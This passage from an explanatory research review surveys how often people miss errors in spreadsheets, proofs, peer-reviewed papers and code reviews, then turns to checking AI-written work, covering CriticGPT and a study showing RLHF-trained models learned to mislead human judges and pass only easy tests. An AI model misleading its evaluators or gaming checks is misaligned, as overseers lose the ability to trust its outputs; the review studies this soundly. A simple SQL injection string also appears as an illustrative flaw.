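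Professional experience makes a modest difference. In *An Empirical Study of Spreadsheet Error-Finding Performance*, Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993) tested 60 people, half of them accountants and half business students, who found an average of 56% of the planted errors. Accountants with a lot of spreadsheet experience did best, at 66%, but the more experienced students did no better than the other students. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1997) gave 113 business students a one-page spreadsheet with eight planted errors. The students found 51% of them. One page is short enough to check cell by cell, so length can't be the only reason people miss errors.

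The chance of missing an error also depends on its type. Howe and Simkin (2006), in *Factors Affecting the Ability to Detect Spreadsheet Errors*, tested 228 students on a spreadsheet planted with several kinds of errors. The students missed almost half of the formula errors but just over a quarter of the data-entry errors. A mistyped entry can look odd on the page, but a wrong formula often produces a believable number, so the reader has to open the cell and work out what it should contain.

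### Mathematical proofs

Mathematicians sometimes disagree about whether a proof of a few lines is valid, even though a proof should be the easiest document to judge, since each step either follows from what came before or doesn't. Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, observed such disagreement among eight mathematicians judging short arguments. When a step wasn't obvious, they sometimes tried it on particular numbers instead of deriving it.

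Inglis and Alcock (2012) found similar disagreement in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, in which they tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates. The students spent more of their time on the formulas. The mathematicians moved back and forth between lines more often, as one would expect if they were looking for unstated reasons why one line follows from another. This way of reading is better suited to finding gaps, but the mathematicians still disagreed.

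A larger study suggests that some of this disagreement has little to do with overlooking errors. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) showed 109 research mathematicians a short argument from undergraduate calculus. About a quarter called it valid and the rest invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it an objection that other mathematicians had raised, and most didn't change their minds. They apparently considered the gap in the argument acceptable, perhaps because they could see how to fill it.

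Counting misses makes sense only when people agree on what counts as an error. Researchers who plant errors decide this in advance, and few experts would dispute that a wrong sum or a biased randomization is an error. But a reader who doesn't flag a skipped step in a proof or an overconfident conclusion may have a different standard from the researcher. Smith mentions that some of the errors planted in the *BMJ* papers concerned interpretation, so a few of the misses there may be disagreements about what counts as an error.

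### Comparing the studies

The table covers serious errors only, where a study separated them from minor ones.

| Study | Artifact and length | Errors | Readers | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | Fictitious trial report, full article | 10 planted | 203 journal reviewers | 66% |
| Godlee et al. | Accepted paper, full article | 8 planted | 221 journal reviewers | 75% |
| Schroter and colleagues | Three trial reports, full articles | 9 planted in each | 418 to 522 journal reviewers per paper | 67% to 71% |
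| Cole and colleagues | Tables and figures of one article | 39 natural | 260 readers, half of them medical students | 95% |
| *Frequency of discrepancies* | 100 trial reports | 479 natural | 3 scientists, each working alone | 54% |
| Galletta and colleagues (1997) | One-page spreadsheet | 8 planted | 113 business students | 49% |
| Panko | One spreadsheet | 8 planted | 60 students, alone | 37% |
| Panko | The same spreadsheet | 8 planted | 20 groups of three students | 17% |
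| Inglis and colleagues (2013) | Proof of a few lines | Experts disagree | 109 mathematicians | About a quarter accepted it |

Students checking a spreadsheet missed a smaller share of errors than experienced medical reviewers did, but this is weak evidence about who reads more carefully because the tasks differed. The students had a small spreadsheet and only had to find errors. Journal reviewers must also judge whether a study is original and worth publishing, and many of the errors planted in their papers required knowledge of statistics or trial design to spot. The three journal experiments are much more alike, and their miss rates all fall between 66% and 75%. That range is a reasonable estimate for expert reviewers reading a full research paper, at least in medicine.

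Most of these artifacts were also far worse than an ordinary draft. A paper with nine major errors gives a reviewer nine chances to notice that something is wrong. If the reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one is 96%, compared with 30% for a paper with a single error. Most reviewers in the *BMJ* trial recommended rejecting papers in which they had missed most of the major errors, but they would have had much less evidence that something was wrong if each paper had contained only one.

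## How often do code reviewers miss bugs?

In experiments, programmers miss roughly half of the ordinary bugs in code they read. How often they miss security flaws depends heavily on the flaw. In one experiment, about a third of reviewers overlooked a well-known flaw, and almost four-fifths overlooked a missing check on a number.

In code review, a programmer usually submits a change, and a review tool shows colleagues the old and new lines side by side. The colleagues comment, the programmer revises, and the change is added to the shared code once the colleagues approve it.

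### A famous flaw and an unfamiliar one

The vacation study from the first section measured how often reviewers miss two flaws. Braz and colleagues recruited developers through web forums, social media and their own contacts, and gave $5 to charity for each completed session. Of the 472 people who opened the study's web page, 146 produced usable reviews, and 105 of those people had at least three years of professional experience. Participants read a code change of about 140 lines in a tool that looked like Gerrit, a popular code-review program.

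Each participant's copy contained one of these flaws, shown here in simplified form:

```
def get_level(employee_id):
    query = "SELECT level FROM employees WHERE id = '" + employee_id + "'"
    return database.fetch_first(query)

def vacation_cost(days, level):
    return days * daily_price(level)
```

The first function is open to SQL injection. If someone enters `' OR '1'='1` as an employee ID, the query matches every employee, because its condition becomes "the ID is blank or 1 equals 1", which is always true. The second function calculates what an employee pays for extra vacation days. At a daily price of 100, an employee who asks to buy −5 days is charged −500, so the company owes the employee money.

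Of the 80 developers who received the SQL flaw, 52 found it, a miss rate of 35%. Of the 66 who received the unchecked quantity, 14 found it, a miss rate of 79%. (The paper's text says 18% found the unchecked quantity, but the counts in its table give 21%.) With groups this small, either rate could be off by about ten percentage points, but the gap between them is 44 points. Braz and colleagues describe the SQL flaw as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of reviewers who found the SQL flaw was about three times the share who found the unchecked quantity.

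Both flaws exist because the program doesn't check what a user types, and adding that check would fix either one. But SQL injection is recognizable because the code builds a query by joining pieces of text. Textbooks print examples of it, and a well-known web comic features it. A reviewer who has learned the pattern can spot it without working out what the function is for. When developers who found it explained why, they most often said that it was common and easy to notice.

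The line that multiplies days by a price contains no such warning sign. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to consider that a user could enter a negative number and work out who would then pay whom. The developers who did this mostly credited a habit of checking inputs. Familiarity may not explain the whole gap, because the experiment used only one flaw of each kind and the two differ in other ways. For example, the negative-number flaw is a missing check, whereas the other is bad code that a reviewer can see.

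Before a second review, participants were told that the code contained a vulnerability. After this warning, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL flaw found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity did. Sixty people, or 41% of all participants, never found the flaw in their copy.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 | 14 |
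| Found it after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 | 45 |
| Miss rate before the warning | 35% | 79% |
| Miss rate after the warning | 19% | 68% |

Nearly half of the reviewers who first missed the SQL flaw found it once they were looking for a security problem, and most of these said they had needed the reminder. Those who never found it most often said they lacked the knowledge or experience.

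Reviewers who never found the unchecked quantity gave more varied reasons. They mentioned inattention ten times, concentrating on other aspects of the code nine times, mistaking the code's ordinary bug for the vulnerability eight times, and lacking knowledge or experience six times. Those who mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability had little reason to keep searching, so the warning might have helped more if the code had contained no other bug. Reviewers gave all these explanations after the researchers had revealed the answer, and people don't always know why they overlooked something.

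Developers may also overestimate how much attention they pay to security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked about 180 developers which issues they focus on during code review, and only nine mentioned security. Once the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always consider it. In an experiment in *Less is More* (2022), only 3% of reviewers without special instructions found one planted vulnerability, and 21% found another. Among reviewers told to focus on security, some of whom had a checklist, about 46% found the first and 62% found the second.

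### Did the volunteers try hard enough?

Volunteers have less at stake than developers at work, so the miss rates in the vacation study might be too high. To limit this problem, Braz and colleagues excluded people who left no comments, and ten others who admitted they hadn't taken the task seriously or had been interrupted for a long time.

The ordinary bug in both versions provides another way to check whether low effort explains the missed vulnerabilities. It was a corner-case bug, which causes trouble only in an unusual situation, and developers commonly look for such bugs in reviews. If low effort were the cause, people who missed the bug should have been more likely to miss the vulnerability. Of the 146 participants, 76 found the bug, and the researchers found no statistically significant link between finding it and finding the vulnerability.

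The counts for the unchecked quantity are more persuasive than the lack of a link, because a sample this small could easily fail to show one. In that group, 37 of the 66 reviewers found the ordinary bug, so they had evidently read the code with some care. Only 14 reviewers caught the unchecked quantity, so at least 23 of those 37 (62%) missed it.

Low effort may still have contributed to the 79%. Almost half of the participants missed the ordinary bug too, and some of them may have been skimming. But even a reviewer careful enough to find an ordinary bug would probably have missed the unchecked quantity.

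Paying reviewers and telling them what to look for doesn't guarantee that they find every bug either. In an earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, researchers hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection. None found all seven, and those with more experience weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some may have had a lower threshold for reporting a problem, or they may have read more of the code.

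### Older comparisons of reading and testing

In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, Myers (1978) had 59 highly experienced professionals look for errors in a small program using seven methods. Inspecting the code worked about as well as methods that involved running it. Individual results varied enormously. In the most effective methods, two people tested the program separately and then combined their findings.

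Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, reused Myers's program, which arranges text into lines, and added three others. The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 errors. The original programmers had made many of these errors, and the researchers planted others. The 74 participants were 42 advanced students and 32 professionals, who averaged ten years of experience and worked for NASA or one of its contractors.

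Each participant checked three programs, using a different method for each:

- In *code reading*, they worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined the pieces into a description of the whole, and compared this with the written specification. They couldn't run the program.
- In *functional testing*, they chose inputs on the basis of the specification, ran the program and looked for wrong results. They couldn't see the code.
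- In *structural testing*, they read the code and chose inputs that would make every statement run at least once. Only afterwards did they receive the specification and check the results against it.

Code reading and functional testing each found a little over half of the errors, and structural testing found 41%. Code readers therefore missed about 46%. The professionals were most used to functional testing but did best with code reading. The differences that Basili and Selby report imply that the professionals found about 60% of the errors by reading, 50% by functional testing and 39% by structural testing.

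Even the professionals missed about two in five errors when they read the code, though some conditions favored them. They had a precise specification, spent an average of almost three hours on each program across the three methods, and had volunteered in the hope of improving testing at their own workplace. But the code had no comments, which Basili and Selby describe as a worst case for readers.

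Testers also missed errors that were visible in the program's output. The inputs they chose made 68% of the errors show up there, but they noticed only about 70% of those.

Basili and Selby's code readers found missing code about as often as wrong code, catching 56% of the errors of omission and 54% of the rest. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers missed the unchecked quantity simply because there was nothing on the page to see. The code readers could notice when the program didn't do something it should because they had a specification to compare it against, whereas the vacation reviewers had to think of the missing rule themselves.

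The professionals also overestimated the share of the program's errors they had found. Their estimates after each session averaged 75%, but the true average was 50%. People who had found more errors tended to give higher estimates, especially after code reading, so the estimates helped show who had done better but were much less useful for judging how many errors remained.

The table compares the experiments from which we can calculate a miss rate for reading code. It includes only reviews in which the reviewers received no warning or special instructions about security.

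| Study | What people read | Readers | Errors | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues | Code change, about 140 lines | 80 developers | SQL injection | 35% |
| Braz and colleagues | Code change, about 140 lines | 66 developers | Unchecked quantity | 79% |
| Braz and colleagues | Both versions of the change | 146 developers | Corner-case bug | 48% |
| *Less is More* | Code change | 33 developers | Two vulnerabilities | 97% and 79% |
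| Basili and Selby | Programs of 145 to 365 lines | 74 professionals and students | 34 errors of many kinds | 46% |

The rates for ordinary bugs, 46% and 48%, are close even though the studies are 36 years apart and used different kinds of readers and code. This is partly luck, since the second figure comes from a single bug. A reasonable starting estimate is that reviewers miss an ordinary bug in a short piece of code about half the time. The rates for security flaws in the table range from 35% to 97%, which is too wide to give a similar estimate.

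### Bugs that got past real reviews

Reviewers at work know their projects better than volunteers do and often have to deal with the bugs they miss, but records from large projects show that they still miss many. In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues examined changes that entered the main code of Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser, during 2013. Mozilla requires at least one reviewer to approve every change. Of 28,127 reviews, 15,188 (54%) had approved a change that the researchers later linked to a bug.

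This 54% is the share of approvals that let a bug through. To calculate the miss rate, which is the share of bugs that reviewers overlook, we would also need to know how many they caught. Suppose reviewers approve 100 changes, 54 of which contain one bug each. If they had caught 54 other bugs before approval, their miss rate would be 50%. If they had caught only six, it would be 90%. The Mozilla study doesn't count the bugs that reviewers caught, so its 54% is consistent with either rate.

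The 54% is uncertain because nobody recorded which change introduced each bug. The researchers inferred this with an algorithm called SZZ, which takes a bug fix, finds the lines it removed or replaced, and looks up the change that had last edited them. If that change predates the bug report, the algorithm counts it as the source of the bug.

This procedure can count too many bugs. Mozilla's tracking system holds requests for new features as well as bug reports, and the researchers had to treat them all as bugs. So when a programmer rewrites a correct line to add a feature, the procedure can count the original line as a bug that its reviewer missed. The researchers also checked a sample by hand and found that 9% of the suspected links involved only comments, blank lines or formatting.

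The procedure can also undercount. It ignores lines that a fix adds, so a fix that consists entirely of new lines can't be traced to any earlier change. For example, if someone repaired the vacation code by inserting a line that rejects negative numbers before the multiplication, the algorithm would not count the review that had missed the problem. The procedure also can't count bugs that nobody had fixed by six months after the study period ended.

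In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared 516 code reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one, all from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. The researchers collected the two groups in different ways, so the share of reviews that missed a defect (374 of 890, or 42%) doesn't measure how often reviewers miss security defects.

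To find the successful reviews, the researchers searched the comments in about 405,000 code reviews for 105 security-related keywords and checked the matches by hand. This search missed reviews in which someone caught a defect without using any of the keywords. To find the unsuccessful reviews, they started from 239 security defects that people later discovered and fixed, and traced each back to the change or changes that introduced it. Defects that nobody has discovered are missing from this group. We don't know which group is less complete.

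Medical researchers call this design a case-control study. They might compare 500 people who have a disease with 500 who don't, to see whether more of the first group smoked. The comparison can show that smoking is linked to the disease, but not how common the disease is, because the researchers chose the group sizes. Paul and colleagues likewise designed their study to find out how the defects reviewers catch differ from those they miss.

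Reviewers caught some types of defect far more often than others. They caught all 53 cases in the data that involved a dangerous function. Dangerous functions are built-in commands such as `strcpy`, which copies text into memory without checking that it fits, and a reviewer can recognize them by name. Reviewers caught only nine of the 81 cases of improper input validation, the category that includes both vacation flaws. Paul and colleagues concluded that reviewers tend to catch defects they can recognize from a few lines and miss those that require running the code or understanding more of the program.

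This matches the vacation experiment, where reviewers did much better with the flaw they could recognize on sight. But the keyword search probably exaggerated the contrast. The keywords include `strcpy` and several similar functions, but not "input", "validate" or "negative", so the search would find the comment "strcpy is unsafe here" but miss "what if this number is below zero?" Reviewers may therefore catch a much larger share of input-validation defects than nine in 81.

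Field data are also hard to interpret because projects don't assign reviewers at random. At Mozilla, reviewers who had completed more reviews were less likely to approve a change that later proved buggy. At Chromium OS, more experienced reviewers were more likely to miss a security defect, which surprised the researchers. Experience might have opposite effects on ordinary bugs and security defects, but it is at least as likely that experienced reviewers at Chromium OS get harder changes to review. An experiment can separate these explanations by giving every reviewer the same code.

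## Which errors are missed most, and under what conditions?

Reviewers miss more bugs when there is more code to read. In one experiment, developers missed 41% of the bugs in a 31-line change and 65% of those in changes of 233 and 490 lines. An error's position, how rare errors are, and other reviewers' comments can also matter, but the evidence for these is weaker, and much of it comes from short programs or word lists.

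### Length

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, to review three changes to a text editor for programmers. The small change contained three bugs, and the two large ones contained nine and ten.

The bugs in the large changes may simply have been harder. For a fairer comparison, the researchers looked at one kind of mistake that appeared in both sizes. In the small change, a function expected a column's old position followed by its new one, but the code that called it supplied them the other way round. In simplified form:

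```
def move_column(old, new):
    ...

move_column(new_position, old_position)
```

Reviewers missed the bug in the small change 24% of the time. They missed two bugs of the same kind in the 490-line change 60% to 68% of the time. Everyone reviewed the small change first, so tiredness might have contributed to the higher miss rate. It probably didn't add much, because reviewers who reached the 490-line change last caught its two bugs about as often as those who reached it second.

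They also read the large changes much faster. They averaged about 16 seconds per displayed line for the small change, 7 for the 233-line change and 3 for the 490-line change. The time a developer spent was the best predictor of how many bugs they found overall. So many of the extra misses in long code are probably search errors, where the reviewer never looks at the line, or recognition errors, where the reviewer looks too briefly to notice anything. Baum and colleagues couldn't tell whether the developers had reached the limits of their concentration or had chosen to make less effort.

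Miss rates don't necessarily keep rising with length. Reviewers missed 65% of the bugs in both large changes, although one was twice as long as the other (the longer one contained a lot of code that had only been moved). The journal experiments can't show whether miss rates rise with length in prose, because they all used full-length papers.

### Errors that span several places

To notice the reversed positions, a reviewer has to compare two pieces of code that may be far apart. Software researchers call such bugs *delocalized*. A report that gives one dose on page 3 and a different dose on page 30 has the same kind of error, because each page looks fine by itself.

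In the 233-line change, reviewers missed 79% of the delocalized bugs and 59% of the others. In the 490-line change, they missed 65% of both kinds, so delocalized bugs aren't always harder to find.

Finding delocalized bugs seems to depend more on memory than finding other bugs does. Of the 50 developers, 45 took a test in which they had to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Their scores correlated weakly with the number of delocalized bugs they found (0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1) and not at all with the number of other bugs. Some developers with high scores still found few delocalized bugs. A reader can look at both parts of a delocalized bug and fail to connect them. This is closest to a recognition error, although an eye tracker might show long looks at each part.

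### Position

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether reviewers miss more bugs in files that a review tool shows last. They gave 106 participants, most of them software developers, a change made up of five files of 44 to 63 lines. One file contained this bug, shown in simplified form:

```
# Customers at levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount.
if level > 2 and level < 5:
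    discount = 0.1
```

The condition should say `level >= 2`. As written, it excludes customers at level 2 from the discount. When the file with this bug came first, 22 of 56 reviewers missed the bug (39%). When it came last, 32 of 50 missed it (64%). The study's abstract reports this as 64% lower odds of finding the bug, which corresponds to a drop of about two-fifths in the share of reviewers who found it, from 61% to 36%.

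Position had less effect on whether reviewers caught a second bug, a missing command that made the program overcharge for shipping to the UK. Reviewers missed it 48% of the time when its file came first and 57% when it came last, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so the extra misses at the end are probably search or recognition errors, as with long changes. These times are only a rough guide, because a file can be on screen while nobody is reading it.

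In Java projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, reviewers also comment less on later files. Fregnan and colleagues found this even after adjusting for the number of changed lines and for test files, which tend to come late in the alphabet and attract few comments. According to Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022), which discusses the same data, comments fall by about 16% with each successive file, so the fifth file would get about half as many as the first.

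Fewer comments needn't mean more missed bugs. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 sets of changes from 182 GitHub projects. When a file changed again in the next set, they checked whether the new change was part of a bug fix. This was true for 56.7% of the files listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. The difference is small, and position may not explain all of it, since only very large sets of changes have a thirtieth file. Some of the fixes may also have been for bugs that predated the review.

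Many reviewers don't follow the order in which files are displayed. Bacchelli (2022) cites research in which reviewers started with the first file in just over half of reviews. So a file's position probably matters less in everyday work than it did for the discount bug.

For prose, *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency* (Ahr, 1959) provides some evidence against the idea that readers get worse at spotting errors over longer texts. Ahr had 216 students proofread 15 pages from a book about Canada. On average, they missed 21% of the typos in the first five pages, 21% in the next five and 24% in the last five. However, typos are easier to spot than errors of reasoning, and 15 pages may be too few for readers to tire.

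### Rare errors

Ahr mainly wanted to know whether people miss more errors when there are fewer to find. Each of six groups of 36 students received a version with a different number of typos, and the number stayed the same throughout the first ten pages.

| Typos per five pages | Share missed | False alarms per student |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 29% | 5.0 |
| 9 | 27% | 3.7 |
| 15 | 22% | 3.4 |
| 30 | 14% | 6.4 |
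| 60 | 15% | 4.8 |
| 120 | 21% | 5.2 |

Students whose texts had the fewest typos missed twice the share missed by students whose texts had 30 per five pages. Ahr's explanation was that people who come across few errors stop expecting them and so become less ready to see the next one. This fits the noisy-channel theory from the section on prose, since a reader who thinks errors are rare has more reason to assume they misread an odd-looking word.

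When typos are rare, readers seem to get worse at telling wrong words from right ones, not just less willing to report a doubtful word. Students who saw 6 typos per five pages missed almost twice the share of typos that students who saw 60 did, but raised about as many false alarms. If they had only been less willing to report doubtful words, they should have raised fewer. Since the correct words were nearly the same for both groups, we can estimate the difference in sensitivity from the shares of typos they caught. It is z(0.853) − z(0.708), or about 0.5 units of d′ in favor of the group with more typos.

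This estimate assumes that false alarms reflect how willing a student was to report a doubtful word. But some students may have marked correct words because they didn't know how to spell them, whatever they expected.

A bigger problem with the experiment is that all 36 students in a group read the same typos, so a few hard ones could raise the whole group's miss rate. Even when the number of typos stayed the same, the miss rate rose from 13% in the first five pages to 30% in the next five in the group with 15 typos, and fell from 34% to 20% in the group with nine. These changes are as large as the supposed effect of rarity. For the last five pages, Ahr split every group into three subgroups and gave them 6, 30 or 120 typos. They missed 25%, 26% and 20% respectively, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

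The kind of typo also mattered. Students missed 26% of the words with a missing letter, 20% of those with two letters swapped and 12% of those with a wrong letter.

The evidence that rarity matters is stronger for tasks that involve watching or checking instruments. In a radar experiment that Ahr cites, people missed 54% of targets when 10 appeared per hour and 12% when 40 did. In another experiment, people checking dials missed 19% of the wrong settings when fewer than 2% of settings were wrong, and 3% when about 18% were. Rarity probably affects proofreading too, but Ahr's experiment is weak evidence for this and can't establish whether rarity affects sensitivity. The subject-verb experiments described earlier are evidence against an effect on sensitivity, because adding blatant errors mainly made readers more willing to call any sentence wrong.

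When errors are rare, the extra misses may be decision errors, mainly because readers become less willing to report possible problems they see. Or they may be recognition errors, if rarity makes readers less likely to notice anything, as Ahr thought.

None of these experiments tested errors as rare as the single serious one that a polished 40-page report might contain. Even Ahr's cleanest manuscript had more than one typo per page. Rarity may also explain part of the effect of length. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, the small code change had a bug about every 10 lines, while the large changes had one every 23 lines and one every 54 lines.

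### Stopping after a find

Radiologists have long known that a doctor who finds one abnormality in an image is more likely to miss another. This is traditionally called *satisfaction of search*, from the idea that people satisfied with one find search less carefully. Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010), in *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, report that the effect also occurs in untrained people doing non-medical searches, and that it depends partly on how common each type of target is.

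Gloskey (2018), in *Visual Search Array Structure and Satisfaction of Search Errors*, tracked people's eyes as they looked for misspellings among separate words. After finding an easy typo, people searched less thoroughly and were less likely to find a hard one. It made no difference whether the words stood in a line or were scattered across the screen.

Many of the resulting misses are search errors. Cain, Adamo and Mitroff (2012), in *What eye-tracking can tell us about multiple-target visual search*, found that in half of these misses, people never looked directly at the second target.

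Experiments with code haven't shown the same effect. In the file-order experiment, 50% of the reviewers who found the discount bug also found the shipping bug, compared with 44% of those who didn't. But careful reviewers are more likely to find both bugs, which could hide a tendency to relax after the first. A better test would be to plant the first bug in only half of the copies, chosen at random, and compare how often reviewers find the second.

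Word lists also differ from documents, because a proofreader who finds one typo on a page usually has to finish the page anyway. People have more reason to stop when they are looking for one particular problem, like the reviewers in the vacation study who mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. So although satisfaction of search is well supported for images and word lists, we don't know how much it matters for connected prose or code.

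### Comments from earlier reviewers

Programmers reviewing a code change can often see colleagues' earlier comments on it. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether such comments draw attention away from other bugs. They gave 85 developers one of two short Java programs, each with three bugs, two of the same type and one of a different type. About half of the developers saw a comment pointing out one of the two same-type bugs.

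In one program, the comment concerned a value that might be *null*, meaning that the program had received nothing where it needed a number. Using a null value can crash a program, but reviewers often assume that some other part of the code has checked for it. The program also contained a null bug that the comment didn't mention. Of the 17 developers who saw no comment, 15 missed this bug (88%), compared with eight of the 21 who saw the comment (38%).

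The comment in the other program pointed out a corner-case bug, a type that developers commonly look for, and it had less effect. Reviewers missed the matching bug 55% of the time with the comment and 68% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

A comment therefore seems to help most when it mentions something that reviewers wouldn't otherwise consider. Several reviewers who missed the null bug said they had focused on the program's logic or never thought that the value could be null. Their misses were probably recognition errors, since they had presumably read the line without seeing anything wrong with it.

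Spadini and colleagues found no significant evidence that comments distracted reviewers from the other type of bug. Across both programs, reviewers missed it 37% of the time with a comment and 29% without one, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest distraction. The programs were also short exercises, and every comment was correct. A colleague who wrongly says a section is fine might have a very different effect.

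### Confidence

People who check work have to decide when to stop. They tend to overestimate how many of the errors they have found, as the professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment did.

*Why We Misjudge Our Own Effectiveness at Finding Software Bugs* found that students were often wrong about which testing technique worked best for them. Only 23 students completed the questionnaire, and the researchers limit their conclusions to junior programmers with little testing experience.

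Fregnan and colleagues also think that developers misjudge what affects their reviews. After the experiment, about 73% of the reviewers said that the file's position hadn't influenced whether they found the discount bug. But those reviewers may have been right. Moving the file from first to last lowered the share who found the bug by 25 percentage points, so about three-quarters of reviewers may have had the same outcome in either position.

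Readers can overestimate how many of the errors they have found because they can count the ones they caught but have nothing to remind them of the ones they missed. If this leads them to stop too soon, they miss any errors in the part they didn't check, and these count as search errors. It is less clear how often this happens, since the more confident participants in Basili and Selby's experiment had generally found more errors.

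## Are errors in AI-written work harder to notice?

People miss many errors in AI-written work, but it's less clear whether they miss more than they would in similar work by a person. The errors may be harder to see, because AI models write fluently and their training removes the mistakes that people notice. Or people may check AI-written work less closely, because they trust it or have too much of it to read. Reading more carefully would help if people are checking less closely, but might do little if the errors are harder to see.

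Programmers often say that bugs in AI-written code are harder to spot because the code looks so polished. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) is one example. The explanation sounds reasonable but needs testing. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent AI text makes doctors trust it too much, but reports that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

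### Planted bugs in ChatGPT's code

The OpenAI experiment from the first section is an early test of how well people check AI-written code. McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant subtle bugs in short Python programs written by ChatGPT, then compared reviews of those programs by other contractors, by ChatGPT and by CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to find mistakes. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code, consult manuals and turn down tasks, but turned down only 4%.

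Both AI models caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. If anything, the choice of bugs should have favored the contractors, since the people planting them were supposed to leave out any that an AI critic caught every time.

McAleese and colleagues thought three things explained most of the gap. The most important was that the contractors wrote shorter reviews. In the training data, human reviews averaged about 126 tokens (words or parts of words) and AI reviews about 310. Some contractors also didn't know enough about the subject of the code, such as a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to find.

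A longer review is more likely to mention the planted bug, but also bugs that don't exist. The AI reviews contained many more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than the human ones. Some of the models' advantage may therefore have come from a lower threshold for reporting a problem rather than a better ability to tell real bugs from imaginary ones.

ChatGPT's own mistakes could be subtle too. In one example, a user asked for a function that opens files only from a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer included this check, shown in simplified form:

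```
if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError
```

The check correctly blocks `/private/salaries.txt`, but it allows `/safedir-private/salaries.txt`, which is in a different folder whose name also starts with `safedir`. CriticGPT identified this error but also exaggerated some lesser problems in the same program.

The researchers also had CriticGPT review many ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person re-examined the answer with the help of its review. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without an AI review, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time.

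The 24% suggests that the first contractors had overlooked real errors in ChatGPT's answers, including errors that nobody had planted. It doesn't show that CriticGPT made people four times better at finding errors, because it covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and these were presumably worse than the average "flawless" answer. Confident criticism can also mislead readers. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), trainers sometimes rated answers wrongly after reading the model's report of a problem that didn't exist.

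In another test, contractors started from a review CriticGPT had written, and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. They often deleted comments but added them less often. The resulting reviews covered serious problems more fully than reviews by people working alone, but no more fully than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's reviews but more than the human ones. So the people mainly helped by removing false alarms, and CriticGPT found most of the bugs.

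CriticGPT was less useful on harder problems. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming problems, one that passed every test and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. The harder the problem, the less often they chose correctly, and reviews by an early critic model made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the critic had too little computing power, because they had sampled many solutions to find a correct one but only one review of each.

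CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI later wrote that it was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. A newer AI code reviewer from OpenAI can use tools and read the rest of the project as well as the changed lines.

In the experiment, experienced programmers missed bugs in short AI-written programs even when they had plenty of time. This can't show that AI errors are especially hard to notice, because people had planted the bugs and no group reviewed human-written code for comparison.

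### Training on human approval

AI companies commonly train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that get high predicted ratings. If raters overlook an error, this process can reward the model for making it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder to notice. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

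In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so judges couldn't read them closely and had to rely partly on the model's argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own inputs.

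The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using ratings predicted either from people's verdicts on similar arguments or from chatbot users' preferences. They had too few human ratings to do the same for the programming model, so they rewarded it for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this method because a pilot study had shown that people usually try only a few simple inputs.

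| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

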